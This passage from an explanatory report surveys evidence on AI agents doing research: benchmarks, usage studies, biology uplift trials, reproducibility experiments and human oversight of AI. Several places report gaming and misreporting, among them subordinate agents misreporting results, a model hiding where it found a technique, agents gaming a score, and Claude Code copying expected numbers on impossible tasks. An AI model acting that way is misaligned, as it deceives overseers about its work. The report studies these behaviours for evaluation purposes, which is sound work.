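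Kirgis and colleagues looked for this kind of behaviour in their own agents and found no significant cases. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. The difference may come from the models or from the task. Epoch asked for a higher score, which an agent can easily get by repeating a run.

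Newer models did better on Epoch's task, probably because they had seen the answer. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of the human technique. It searched the code it had been given for the technique's abbreviation, but its write-up didn't mention where the method came from. Anyone who judged the work by its score alone would have credited Astra with inventing the method. Fable 5.1 also seemed to know the technique but gave up on building it after several disappointing experiments, so even a known idea was hard for the models to carry out.

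### Sound data, false alarms

These projects were all about AI, whereas DISCERN tests models on 203 life-science tasks, based on public data about subjects such as genetic variants, gene activity and protein stability. Huang and colleagues planted defects in some of the data and didn't say in the instructions which data were defective. The table shows how often the eight models got a perfect score.

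| What the agent has to do | Number of tasks | Perfect scores |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the data are sound, and deal with any defect | 79 | 60.8% |
| Analyse the data correctly and judge how far to trust the result | 102 | 34.2% |
| Propose a hypothesis and respond to critics, or justify not proposing one | 22 | 0.6% |

The last figure understates the models' ability, because a hypothesis gets a perfect score only if it earns full marks for evidence, reasoning and novelty. GPT-6 Astra, which did best overall, averaged 86 points out of 100 on the data, 77 on the analysis and 73 on the hypotheses. Huang and colleagues list no scores for human scientists, so it is hard to say how a competent biologist would score.

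More surprisingly, the models often failed to accept sound data sets. Each model examined eight of these, and together they accepted the data in only 19 of 64 cases. Claude Opus 5 accepted five of its eight, and Astra accepted one.

This matters to anyone who uses a model as a checker. Suppose that 10 of 100 data sets have a defect, and that a model flags all 10 but also flags 70 percent of the sound ones, which is close to the measured average. Of its 73 alarms, 63 would be false. An expert could look into the alarms and dismiss most of them. Somebody like Ana would have to either believe them all and throw away good data, or ignore them all. The rates for individual models are very rough, because each was tested on only eight sound data sets. An agent looking for defects may also find more of them than it would in ordinary work.

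When the models recognized a real problem in an analysis, they often failed to account for it in their conclusions. In 126 of the 425 cases (30 percent) where a model got full marks for spotting the problem, it got only half marks for how well its conclusions reflected the reliability of the result. Similarly, the detector paper's agent recognized that its tests were narrow but still drew a sweeping conclusion.

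Performance also varied widely between subjects. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, scored 100 for preparing data about proteins and 3.5 for analysing experiments that switch genes off with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A user who had seen only its work on proteins would have had no warning that it would do so badly on the CRISPR experiments. Within statistical genetics, the models' average score ranged from 77 for locating regions of the genome associated with a disease to 33 for linking predicted gene activity to disease.

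Hypotheses were the weakest part of the models' work. Of the 94 they submitted, 44 got no credit for novelty, for instance because they merely restated an unexpected result. When the evidence conflicted with the model's predictions, Kimi K3 proposed a hypothesis in 92 percent of cases, while Astra never did. Astra often had a sensible reason not to propose one, but a scientist who never did so would never follow up a surprising result.

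Some responses were good. In one case, AI critics pointed out that two signals measured around the same gene didn't necessarily overlap, because one measurement covered a much wider region. The Chinese model DeepSeek narrowed its claim and proposed experiments to test whether they overlapped. Its response scored 95.7 out of 100. Another language model assigned these scores, which people then reviewed. Nobody has tested the hypotheses in a laboratory.

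### Which of these is better?

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing charts. People grade the results against the standard they expect of employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Astra made one mistake in a pilot experiment that would have been embarrassing in print. It allowed the models it was testing too little text to finish their work, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

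In November Epoch tested six models, including newer versions of both. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the staff standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Hong and colleagues reported that in October the models had done better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement.

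Comparing two pieces of research also takes judgement, and a model might rate its own output above better human work. This would be a serious problem for using models to check other models. A research group might have an agent write ten analyses and ask a model to choose the best, or ask it whether an expert's correction improves a draft. If the model favours work that resembles its own, it may reject the correction. Asking it five times wouldn't help, because its errors would all favour the same kind of work. A different model might have a different bias, or it might share this one, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

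Finding faults is safer than choosing between versions, because a preference for one analysis over another gives a person nothing definite to confirm.

The AI reviews in the NeurIPS experiment are somewhat reassuring, because the agents' own reviewers repeatedly rejected AI-written drafts. But their usual verdict was "Weak Reject", which was milder than the original authors' verdicts. One external reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that both papers were bad, so they can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognize quality or simply reject everything. Testing this would require having them review good papers too.

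### Successes in the laboratory

AI proposals have held up best where an experiment could test them. In November 2026 OpenAI reported on proteins whose shapes GPT-6.2 had designed to attach to chosen target molecules. In laboratory tests, 35 of 322 proteins did so (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*). That is 11 percent, not much higher than the 6.5 percent of Aletheia's Erdős answers that were correct and answered the intended question. But the laboratory tests showed which proteins worked, so nobody had to read 322 arguments to find them.

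The people involved therefore needed a laboratory that could make and test the proteins, and a target worth attaching to, but they didn't need to be able to tell from a design whether it would work. A protein that attaches to its target may still be useless as a medicine, for instance because it also attaches to other things, and finding that out takes further experiments.

Machines were making laboratory discoveries before language models existed. Ding and colleagues recount that in 2009 a robot called Adam became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by itself. Adam was part of a programme, begun in yeast genetics, whose robots formed hypotheses, tested them and interpreted the results. Its builders had it record each hypothesis and its origin in a form that others could audit. Many of today's systems can do far more than Adam but keep worse records of their work.

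Laboratory results still need interpreting, however. A-Lab, an automated laboratory, reported making dozens of new inorganic compounds, but critics later questioned how it had identified them. The robots had made materials, but identifying them took expert judgement, and the count of new compounds depended on those identifications.

Theoretical physicists often have no experiment to run, but they can at least follow the derivation. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in the field.

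### Successes with a number to beat

Some computing research has a check nearly as good as Lean's. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, repeats one calculation so often that engineers compete to make it faster. In January 2026 an AI method called TTT-Discover beat the best human version by more than 15 percent. The LessWrong essay *an apple picking model for ai r and d* recounts that the expert engineers who had set the task called the result "legit" and said the strategy was "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

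The engineers had already picked a calculation worth speeding up and defined what counted as faster, which is the part that agents find hard. They also read the winning program, which was sensible given what Fable 5 and Sol did to raise their scores.

The essay compares this with a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. One of the largest improvements, a technique called Muon, came from original research by people and cut training time by 21 percent. AI systems have contributed to several recent improvements. The contest can reward work by either people or AI because entries are judged on training time, regardless of who had the idea.

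AI also seems to be speeding up AI research as a whole. In November METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a study of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

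This is compatible with the two rejected papers. Anthropic has many expert researchers, so METR's estimate is for agents and experts working together, whereas Kirgis and colleagues deliberately left the experts out until the end. Much of AI development may also consist of improving a predefined score, though Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of it depends on open-ended questions like theirs.

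Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from its test and now partly automates it. A staff member could tell at a glance whether the chart was any good.

### Good studies of other people's questions

Social science has no such clock or binding test, but models have become good at parts of it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies than the published ones. In January, Hall and Myers were excited that AI could take a question from a person, collect and analyse the data, and write up the results. By November they regarded that as almost trivial.

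But the models mostly failed to choose better questions than the political scientist had. A much larger experiment, with 900 AI agents in 35 simulated laboratories, had a similar outcome. The agents produced rigorous research, but it was less novel than human work and still needed human guidance, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026).

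Much of what graduate students in the social sciences learn is how to design a study. If models now do this better than a leading scholar, a novice with a good question could get a well-designed study without that training. Choosing the question is still harder for models than designing the study, and a novice may not be much better at it than they are.

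## Do experts do better with AI than novices do?

Usage records cover far more people than a single case such as Tao's. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) draws on about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with the coding agent Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026.

In a typical session, the person sends about four instructions. After each one, Claude reads files, writes code and runs commands by itself. People make about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it, so they contribute mostly by directing.

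### How a model rated the users

To protect privacy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts instead of a researcher. It rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user framed instructions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. The rating measures expertise in the specific task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which accounting rules a program must enforce and spotting the case the program gets wrong.

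The model also judged whether each person had achieved what they set out to do. A session is a *verified success* if the model judged it successful and the transcript contains hard evidence, such as passing tests, finished code saved to the project's records, or the user confirming that the result works. Many successful sessions leave no such evidence, so verified success rates are low even for experts.

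| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate to expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success in sessions that hit trouble | 4% | up to 15% |
| At least partial success in sessions that hit trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

A session "hit trouble" if the transcript showed clear signs of failure, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

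Verified success roughly doubles from novice to intermediate users, then rises by only about five points from intermediate to expert users. Anthropic concludes that a working grasp of the subject brings most of the benefit and that deep specialization adds only a little.

Occupation matters even less, which suggests that knowing the problem matters more than knowing how to program. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time and everyone else 29 percent. They reached at least partial success 89 and 88 percent of the time, respectively. Managers did slightly better than software engineers on verified success, though Anthropic suspects that managers may be more likely to say when they have got what they wanted.

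Experts also get more work out of each instruction. Claude takes about five actions and produces 600 words of output in response to a typical novice's prompt, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's. But much of this difference comes from the kind of work experts do. After Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale added 9 percent more actions and 13 percent more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that amounts to about 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the output, compared with 2.4 and 5.3 times in the raw figures.

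### One transcript, two ratings

The model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so each rating could influence the other. Suppose two people who know equally little ask Claude for the same program. One gets a working version immediately and asks for two specific refinements. The other gets a broken version and, after three failed repairs, types "still doesn't work". The first person looks more expert but was only luckier. Rating each user's expertise from the opening message alone, before anything has gone right or wrong, would remove most of this problem.

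The ratings of expertise and success also overlap. Asking Claude to verify its work counts as a sign of expertise, and it also makes Claude run the tests that count as evidence of success. A user who never asks for tests may get an equally good program but is less likely to have a verified success. This overlap can't easily explain the whole gap, because novices also did worse on partial success, which requires no hard evidence. But a model rated partial success too, and it may have been more likely to rate the same result as good when the user sounded competent.

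Other errors could make the gap look smaller than it is by putting some novices in the expert group. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), people took a test with help from an AI assistant. Novices often copied the exam questions into their messages almost word for word, despite instructions not to, so their messages contained more jargon and seemed *more* expert. A Claude Code user who pastes in a colleague's specification could be misclassified as an expert in the same way.

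Anthropic compared sessions that had the same kind of work, similar estimated value, and the same month, subject, and type of user (in a software job or not). This largely accounts for the possibility that experts choose easier kinds of work, or that more of them used Claude Code in the later months, when the models were better. It can't correct an expertise rating that depends on how the session went, because matched sessions can still differ in luck. The comparison also doesn't control for general ability or practice with the tool.

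The sessions that hit trouble are harder to interpret, because experts run into trouble less often and on more valuable tasks. Anthropic thinks this may explain part of the difference in recovery rates. But if the experts were stuck on harder problems, recovering should have been harder for them, so their real advantage may be larger than the measured difference.

Most of the sessions also involved software rather than science. Writing, fixing and testing code made up 56 percent of them, and running software another 17 percent. Only 13 percent were for analysing data or writing documents. A mistake in a program often causes a crash or a failed test, but Ana's study of swifts would probably have counted as a verified success, because she was satisfied with it even though it answered the wrong question.

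The study is therefore reasonable evidence that knowing a subject helps people direct an agent, but it is very little evidence that this knowledge helps them check the agent's work. The finding that competence is nearly as good as mastery may not apply to checking research, since even Gowers needed a specialist to judge his harder result.

### Practice with the tool

Practice also seems to help. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The earlier group's conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, again in Claude's judgement. When Anthropic compared conversations about the same narrow task, such as valuing a company, the difference fell to about 3 points. When it also controlled for the model, the country and the type of use, the difference was about 4 points.

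These people may have learned to use Claude better. But early adopters may also have differed from later users from the start, and those who were disappointed may have left. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 60 percent of their conversations and half in 70 percent, for an average of 65 percent. If neither group improves but the first gives up within six months, the remaining users will average 70 percent, 5 points higher than new users. Anthropic acknowledges both problems.

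The result also makes the Claude Code study harder to interpret. Someone who has used Claude for a year probably writes more precise instructions and knows what to ask it to verify, and the study's model counts both as signs of expertise in the subject.

Two smaller studies tried to separate skill with AI from knowledge of the subject, with opposite results. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject on their own, either with a language model or with traditional materials. Skill at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and verifying them predicted who benefited from it, but grades and prior knowledge didn't. People who lacked this skill gained little or did worse.

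Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2026), in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, followed 36 graduate students, in fields from business to computer science, through a data-analysis course. When the students had plenty of time, technical experience predicted how well they did with AI, but familiarity with AI did not. Under time pressure, the advantage of technical experience may have disappeared.

The difference may arise because Anand and Idan's participants were all learning the subject and none was an expert, whereas some of the students in the other study had years of programming experience. The two studies also measured different things, since the students reported their own familiarity with AI, and people can use a tool often without using it well. Anand and Idan count verifying an answer as a skill with AI, but this is easier for someone who knows the subject.

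### Finished work and valid work

The same three researchers and four from Microsoft then ran an experiment that avoids the problem of rating expertise from a transcript. In Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, they surveyed 20 professionals at a large technology company about their experience in data science, and used the answers to class eight as experts and twelve as novices. Everyone then had 30 minutes to do the same task with the same AI agent.

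The task, which the company had once used in hiring, was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data contain no record of who left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to construct a substitute. Without guidance, the agent tends to do this circularly. For instance, it might label everyone who works long hours as likely to leave, then train a model to predict that label from hours worked. The model scores above 90 percent, but it has only recovered the agent's own definition, so the score is no evidence that it can predict who will leave. Eleven of the 20 submissions had this flaw.

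Novices finished more of the task. Half of them produced a program that ran from start to finish with example results, compared with two of the eight experts. But the experts' work scored 59 percent for validity and the novices' 50 percent. On questions about what they had just built, experts averaged 51 percent and novices 22 percent. Two novices, both designers, handed in complete work but scored zero for understanding. Two experts but no novices realized their models were circular.

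Some of these novices would have done better than the experts by the standards of the Claude Code study, because they produced a program that ran. The experts spent more of their half hour breaking the problem down and questioning the agent's output, and might have finished given an afternoon.

Expertise didn't help the experts who didn't apply it. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding. One expert, a data scientist for more than ten years, gave the whole job to three AI agents, didn't look at their intermediate work, and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

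With so few people, the difference in validity could easily be due to chance. The difference in understanding is much larger, but the participants rated their own expertise and all worked for one company. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

### Novices answering biology questions

None of these comparisons between experts and novices shows what the same people would have achieved without AI, but two trials from February 2026 do show this for novices in biology. Researchers ran these trials mainly because they worried that AI could help people misuse biology, but the results also bear on whether AI can replace training.

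The first study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They were given difficult questions and computer-based tasks from eight tests. Some could use several leading models of mid-2025, while others had only the internet. Both groups had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

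The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. This figure is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the change in the share of correct answers. Without AI, the novices were right about 5 percent of the time, which is odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.22, or a success rate of about 18 percent. The paper reports accuracy with AI of just over 17 percent, about three and a half times the rate without it. That is a large effect, but the novices with AI were still wrong most of the time.

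Four of the tests also had scores from experts, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. On one of those three, the novices scored 41 percent and the experts 31 percent. On the test the experts won, the novices scored 25 percent and the experts 33 percent. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues. They also could not use AI, so the trial can't show whether experts would have gained more from it than novices did, or how far ahead they would have finished.

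The models often did better alone than with a novice. On two of the tests, novices with AI scored 25 and 42 percent, while models alone scored 49 and 61 percent. Many novices would have scored higher by copying a model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. About 83 percent of novices with AI tried to verify the answers, and some presumably rejected correct ones. An exception was a short-answer test, on which the novices scored 28 percent and the best model scored 21 percent.

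The novices were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, those with AI scored about 45 percent on average, and those without it scored about 35 percent. AI helped a little, but a novice who used it and acted only on answers they were certain of would still have been wrong more often than right.

### Novices at the laboratory bench

The second trial tested hands-on laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI and the internet or only the internet. The participants worked on five tasks without a teacher, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome was whether a person completed a core sequence of three tasks.

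Four of the 77 people in the AI group finished (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6 percent). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI hurt, and only weak evidence that it didn't help. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

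The less complete results slightly favour AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes some harm as well as a large benefit.

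The results differ from the first trial's partly because the two trials defined success differently. A model can supply the written answer to a test question, but in a laboratory the person still has to carry out the instructions. Some of the necessary skills, such as keeping equipment sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are hard to learn from text. Both groups said YouTube helped them most, ahead of any single model.

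Asking for help was also harder than in biology tests, where experts write the questions and use the right technical terms. A novice at the bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and recognize when the reply is incomplete. The models often gave wrong details for one of the tasks, and these participants would have struggled to notice. Hong and colleagues also suspect that participants didn't use the models as well as they could have, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph. But on the one task that enough people completed for a comparison, those who used AI more weren't significantly more successful.

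Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

All the participants in this trial were beginners, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Trained biologists already have the manual skills, so they might have gained more from the same advice, or might not have needed it.

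### Who gains most, and who ends up best

The biology trials measured how much novices gain from AI, while the Claude Code study measured how well people do when they all have it. Novices can gain more from AI than experts do and still produce worse work. Suppose a novice and an expert each do a task with and without AI, and a judge marks the work out of 100.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
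| Novice | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Expert | 70 | 80 | 10 |

The novice gains three times as much, but the expert's work is still better. The gain, in the last column, is more relevant to deciding who should get access to AI, while the score with AI, in the column before it, is more relevant to choosing who should run an AI-assisted project. Marking out of 100 also makes the novice's gain look larger by comparison, because the expert's score can rise by only 30 points.

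In a trial in Argentina, AI helped less educated people more, but more educated people still did better. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 2026) asked 1,174 adults to diagnose a business problem from several documents, and gave some of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary). AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834, which cut the gap by three quarters, to 0.139. The more educated group wrote more detailed prompts and organized their work with the assistant somewhat better. The task needed no specialist knowledge, so the trial compares people by general education, not by expertise in a subject.

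The best-known workplace study also found that the least skilled gained most. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company as it introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. With the tool, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30 percent more, and agents who had the tool and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The best agents barely gained, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

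A trial with small-business owners in Kenya had very different results. Nicholas Otis and colleagues recruited 640 owners, according to Columbia Business School, and gave a random half an AI adviser built on GPT-4. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with the adviser, while those that had been doing well may have done over 15 percent better. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different pieces of it.

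*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI in university teaching, offers an explanation for these conflicting results. Weaker users catch up when the AI supplies expertise they lack, or when its output is reliably good for the task. The customer-support tool was trained on the conversations of the company's most successful agents, so beginners who followed its suggestions were copying good practice. The gap widens when users have to decide what to accept, as the Kenyan owners did. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, finds that less skilled people gain most on well-defined tasks and more skilled people on complex, open-ended ones.

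The type of work can't explain every difference, though. Cruces and colleagues describe conflicting results even among studies of programmers. Three field experiments with 4,867 developers found larger gains among the less experienced, while data on more than 160,000 developers showed gains mostly among the experienced. The second result is observational, so the developers may have differed in other ways.

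On this account, research includes both kinds of task. A novice who has Lean check a proof doesn't have to decide which steps to believe, but someone who has an agent explore an open question must choose between plausible suggestions, as the Kenyan owners did. Expertise should help more on open questions, but none of these studies randomly assigned AI to both experts and novices working on a research question.

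Whether AI helps a group of people can depend on the task. In an experiment with 758 management consultants, the half who started out weaker improved by about 43 percent on tasks the AI could do well, while the stronger half improved by 17 percent. On a task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

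## Does expert oversight improve AI-generated research?

Like the experiment with management consultants, a trial in social science compared experts with and without AI, but it added a third group who had to let the AI lead. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. Each team spent a day checking a published study in economics, political science or psychology.

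### Three ways to check a study

Every team received an article with its authors' data and code, and had seven hours for three tasks. The first was to reproduce a few of the main results by running the code on the data and getting the published numbers. The second was to find coding errors, such as a faulty merger of two datasets. The third was to propose and run two robustness checks, which test whether a result holds under a different reasonable choice, such as leaving out an unusual year.

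Results that can be reproduced often don't hold up when the analysis changes. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* reproduced more than 85 percent of the claims in 110 articles, but when it varied the analysis, only 72 percent of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept the same direction.

A third of the teams worked without AI, and another third could use ChatGPT however they liked. The remaining teams, called AI-led in the trial, were not allowed to read the article or look at the data or code. They uploaded everything to ChatGPT, asked it what to do, and ran only the code it gave them. The organizers trusted these teams to follow the rules.

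The AI-led teams had about as much expertise as the others but could hardly apply it. The trial therefore tests what happens when experts stop directing the work, and it doesn't show how well novices would have done.

| Outcome | Without AI (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 31 (94%) | 32 (91%) | 13 (37%) |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
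| Major errors found (per team) | 56 (1.70) | 26 (0.74) | 8 (0.23) |
| Minor errors found (per team) | 33 (1.00) | 49 (1.40) | 24 (0.69) |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 29 (88%) | 30 (86%) | 22 (63%) |
| Ran two good robustness checks | 26 (79%) | 28 (80%) | 16 (46%) |

A major error is one that could in theory change the result. The totals count an error again each time another team found it.

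### Less direction, more AI

Teams did much worse when experts didn't direct the work. Six of the 35 AI-led teams didn't propose a single good robustness check, while every other team proposed at least one. The software was probably part of the reason. ChatGPT could run Python by itself, but the studies they were working with used Stata or R, two other statistical languages. In later interviews, members of AI-led teams described long rounds of debugging and confident but wrong answers from ChatGPT.

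Giving experts an AI assistant didn't help them either. AI-assisted teams reproduced about as many studies as teams without AI, were no faster, and proposed equally good robustness checks. But they found fewer than half as many major errors per team. After Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for factors like team size and seniority, the gap was about one major error per team, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

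The second result is less certain than the first. The number of major errors found varied widely among the teams without AI, so a few very successful teams may account for much of the gap. Without the adjustments, the difference is barely statistically significant. The AI-assisted teams also did about as well as the teams without AI at finding errors the organizers knew of in advance. Across all the groups, teams missed an average of 85 percent of these errors.

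It isn't clear why ChatGPT would have made experts worse at finding major errors. They may have trusted it to read the code for them. They may also have spent their time on minor errors, since they found slightly more of those. But the AI-assisted teams that used ChatGPT most found more errors of both kinds than those that used it least, which is the opposite of what too much trust would produce. With only 35 teams, that difference could be due to chance.

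### Reproducing papers in 2026

The 37 percent figure is now out of date. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o at seven events between February and November 2024. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers, with no human help. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4 percent of the tasks right and reproduced 78 percent of the papers in full. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, reproduced only 35.8 percent. Codex often failed when a software package was missing or when the code referred to a folder on the original author's computer, whereas Claude Code fixed such problems every time.

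The papers and scoring differ from those in the 2024 trial, but the agents' task was similar because people had already reproduced the results in both cases. Rerunning finished code evidently no longer requires an expert.

Alizadeh and colleagues also found a fault that an overseer would miss by comparing only the final numbers with the published ones. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code were missing. Both agents recognized all ten when given only the data and code. When they could also read the published article, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3 percent, because it tended to copy the expected number from the article.

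Complete data and code also make reproducing a study much easier. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that tried to reproduce articles from a leading psychology journal. The teams fully reproduced 58.2 percent of the articles when they started from the final dataset, but only 28.4 percent when they started from the raw data, because they had to reconstruct how the original researchers had cleaned the data and whom they had excluded.

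Experts can also direct the research before the agent starts. In *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026), people write a template for each type of study, specifying what to estimate and which robustness checks to run. The software then applies the template to one paper after another.

### Finding errors and ranking them

AI has improved at finding errors too. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested AI checkers on policy research with known errors. In early 2025 the models found about 30 percent of the errors. In July 2026 the best one found 99 percent in papers with a single error. In controlled trials that *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes, human reviewers found only between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had inserted into manuscripts, and training helped little. If Brodeur's trial took place today, the AI-assisted teams might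 well find the most major errors.

Readers would then have to decide which errors matter. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a model over the data and code of 4,452 economics articles, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them or their appendices. A reader who took every flag as a reason for distrust would distrust more than three-quarters of the articles.

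*AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes an account of a more selective exercise by The Economist and the company Refine. Several AI models reviewed 100 papers that leading economics journals had accepted, and a person looked for serious errors. The models flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. The extract also describes an experiment in economic theory, in which AI made it easier to check a suspected flaw but didn't reliably replace the human judgement needed to find it. That seems to conflict with the 99 percent figure, but a mistake in a theoretical argument may be harder to spot than an error of a known type.

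AI-written papers need this checking more than most. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an AI checker examine 1,000 policy papers that AI had produced from start to finish. It found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them. The Economist's figure for human-written papers is far lower, but the two figures come from different methods, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Better agents haven't yet made experts visibly more productive. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial, begun in March 2026, that gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of Claude Code. After six months, they had started 14 percent more empirical projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to produce a social science paper, and many in the control group also used AI. The trial also did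 not establish whether the papers it counted were correct.

### Better than the expert, worse than the AI

Brodeur's experts were better than the AI they had. When the AI is better, an expert who oversees it may make the result worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

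When people outperformed the AI, combining the two worked better than either alone, beating people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In over 95 percent of the systems, a person saw the AI's suggestion and made the final decision, so most of these experiments tested human oversight.

An overseer can accept the AI's answer when it is wrong (over-reliance) or overrule it when it is right (often called under-reliance). Telling overseers to be more sceptical reduces the first mistake but may cause more of the second.

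Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that used the same design for two tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. People who saw the AI's answer were right 69 percent of the time, so they would have done better to accept it every time. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, and people with the AI were right 90 percent of the time.

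Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is only a hypothesis, because the experiments they pooled didn't measure that judgement separately. In most of the experiments, people chose from a fixed set of options. All the experiments came out before July 2023, so few could have used anything like today's models. On tasks where people created something, such as text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though this could be chance.

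### An 80 percent expert and a 90 percent model

An expert can improve a model's research without being more accurate than the model. Suppose both answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code contains a major error. The model gets 90 right and the expert, working alone, gets 80. Both are wrong on 4 questions, so only the model is wrong on 6 and only the expert is wrong on 16. They therefore disagree on 22.

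The expert now sees the model's answers and has the final say. When the expert and the model agree, the answer stands, so the result depends on how the expert resolves the 22 disagreements.

| When the expert overrules the model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 of 6 | 0 of 16 | 90% |
| Always | 6 of 6 | 16 of 16 | 80% |
| Half the time, at random | 3 of 6 | 8 of 16 | 85% |
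| Mostly when the model is wrong | 5 of 6 | 2 of 16 | 93% |
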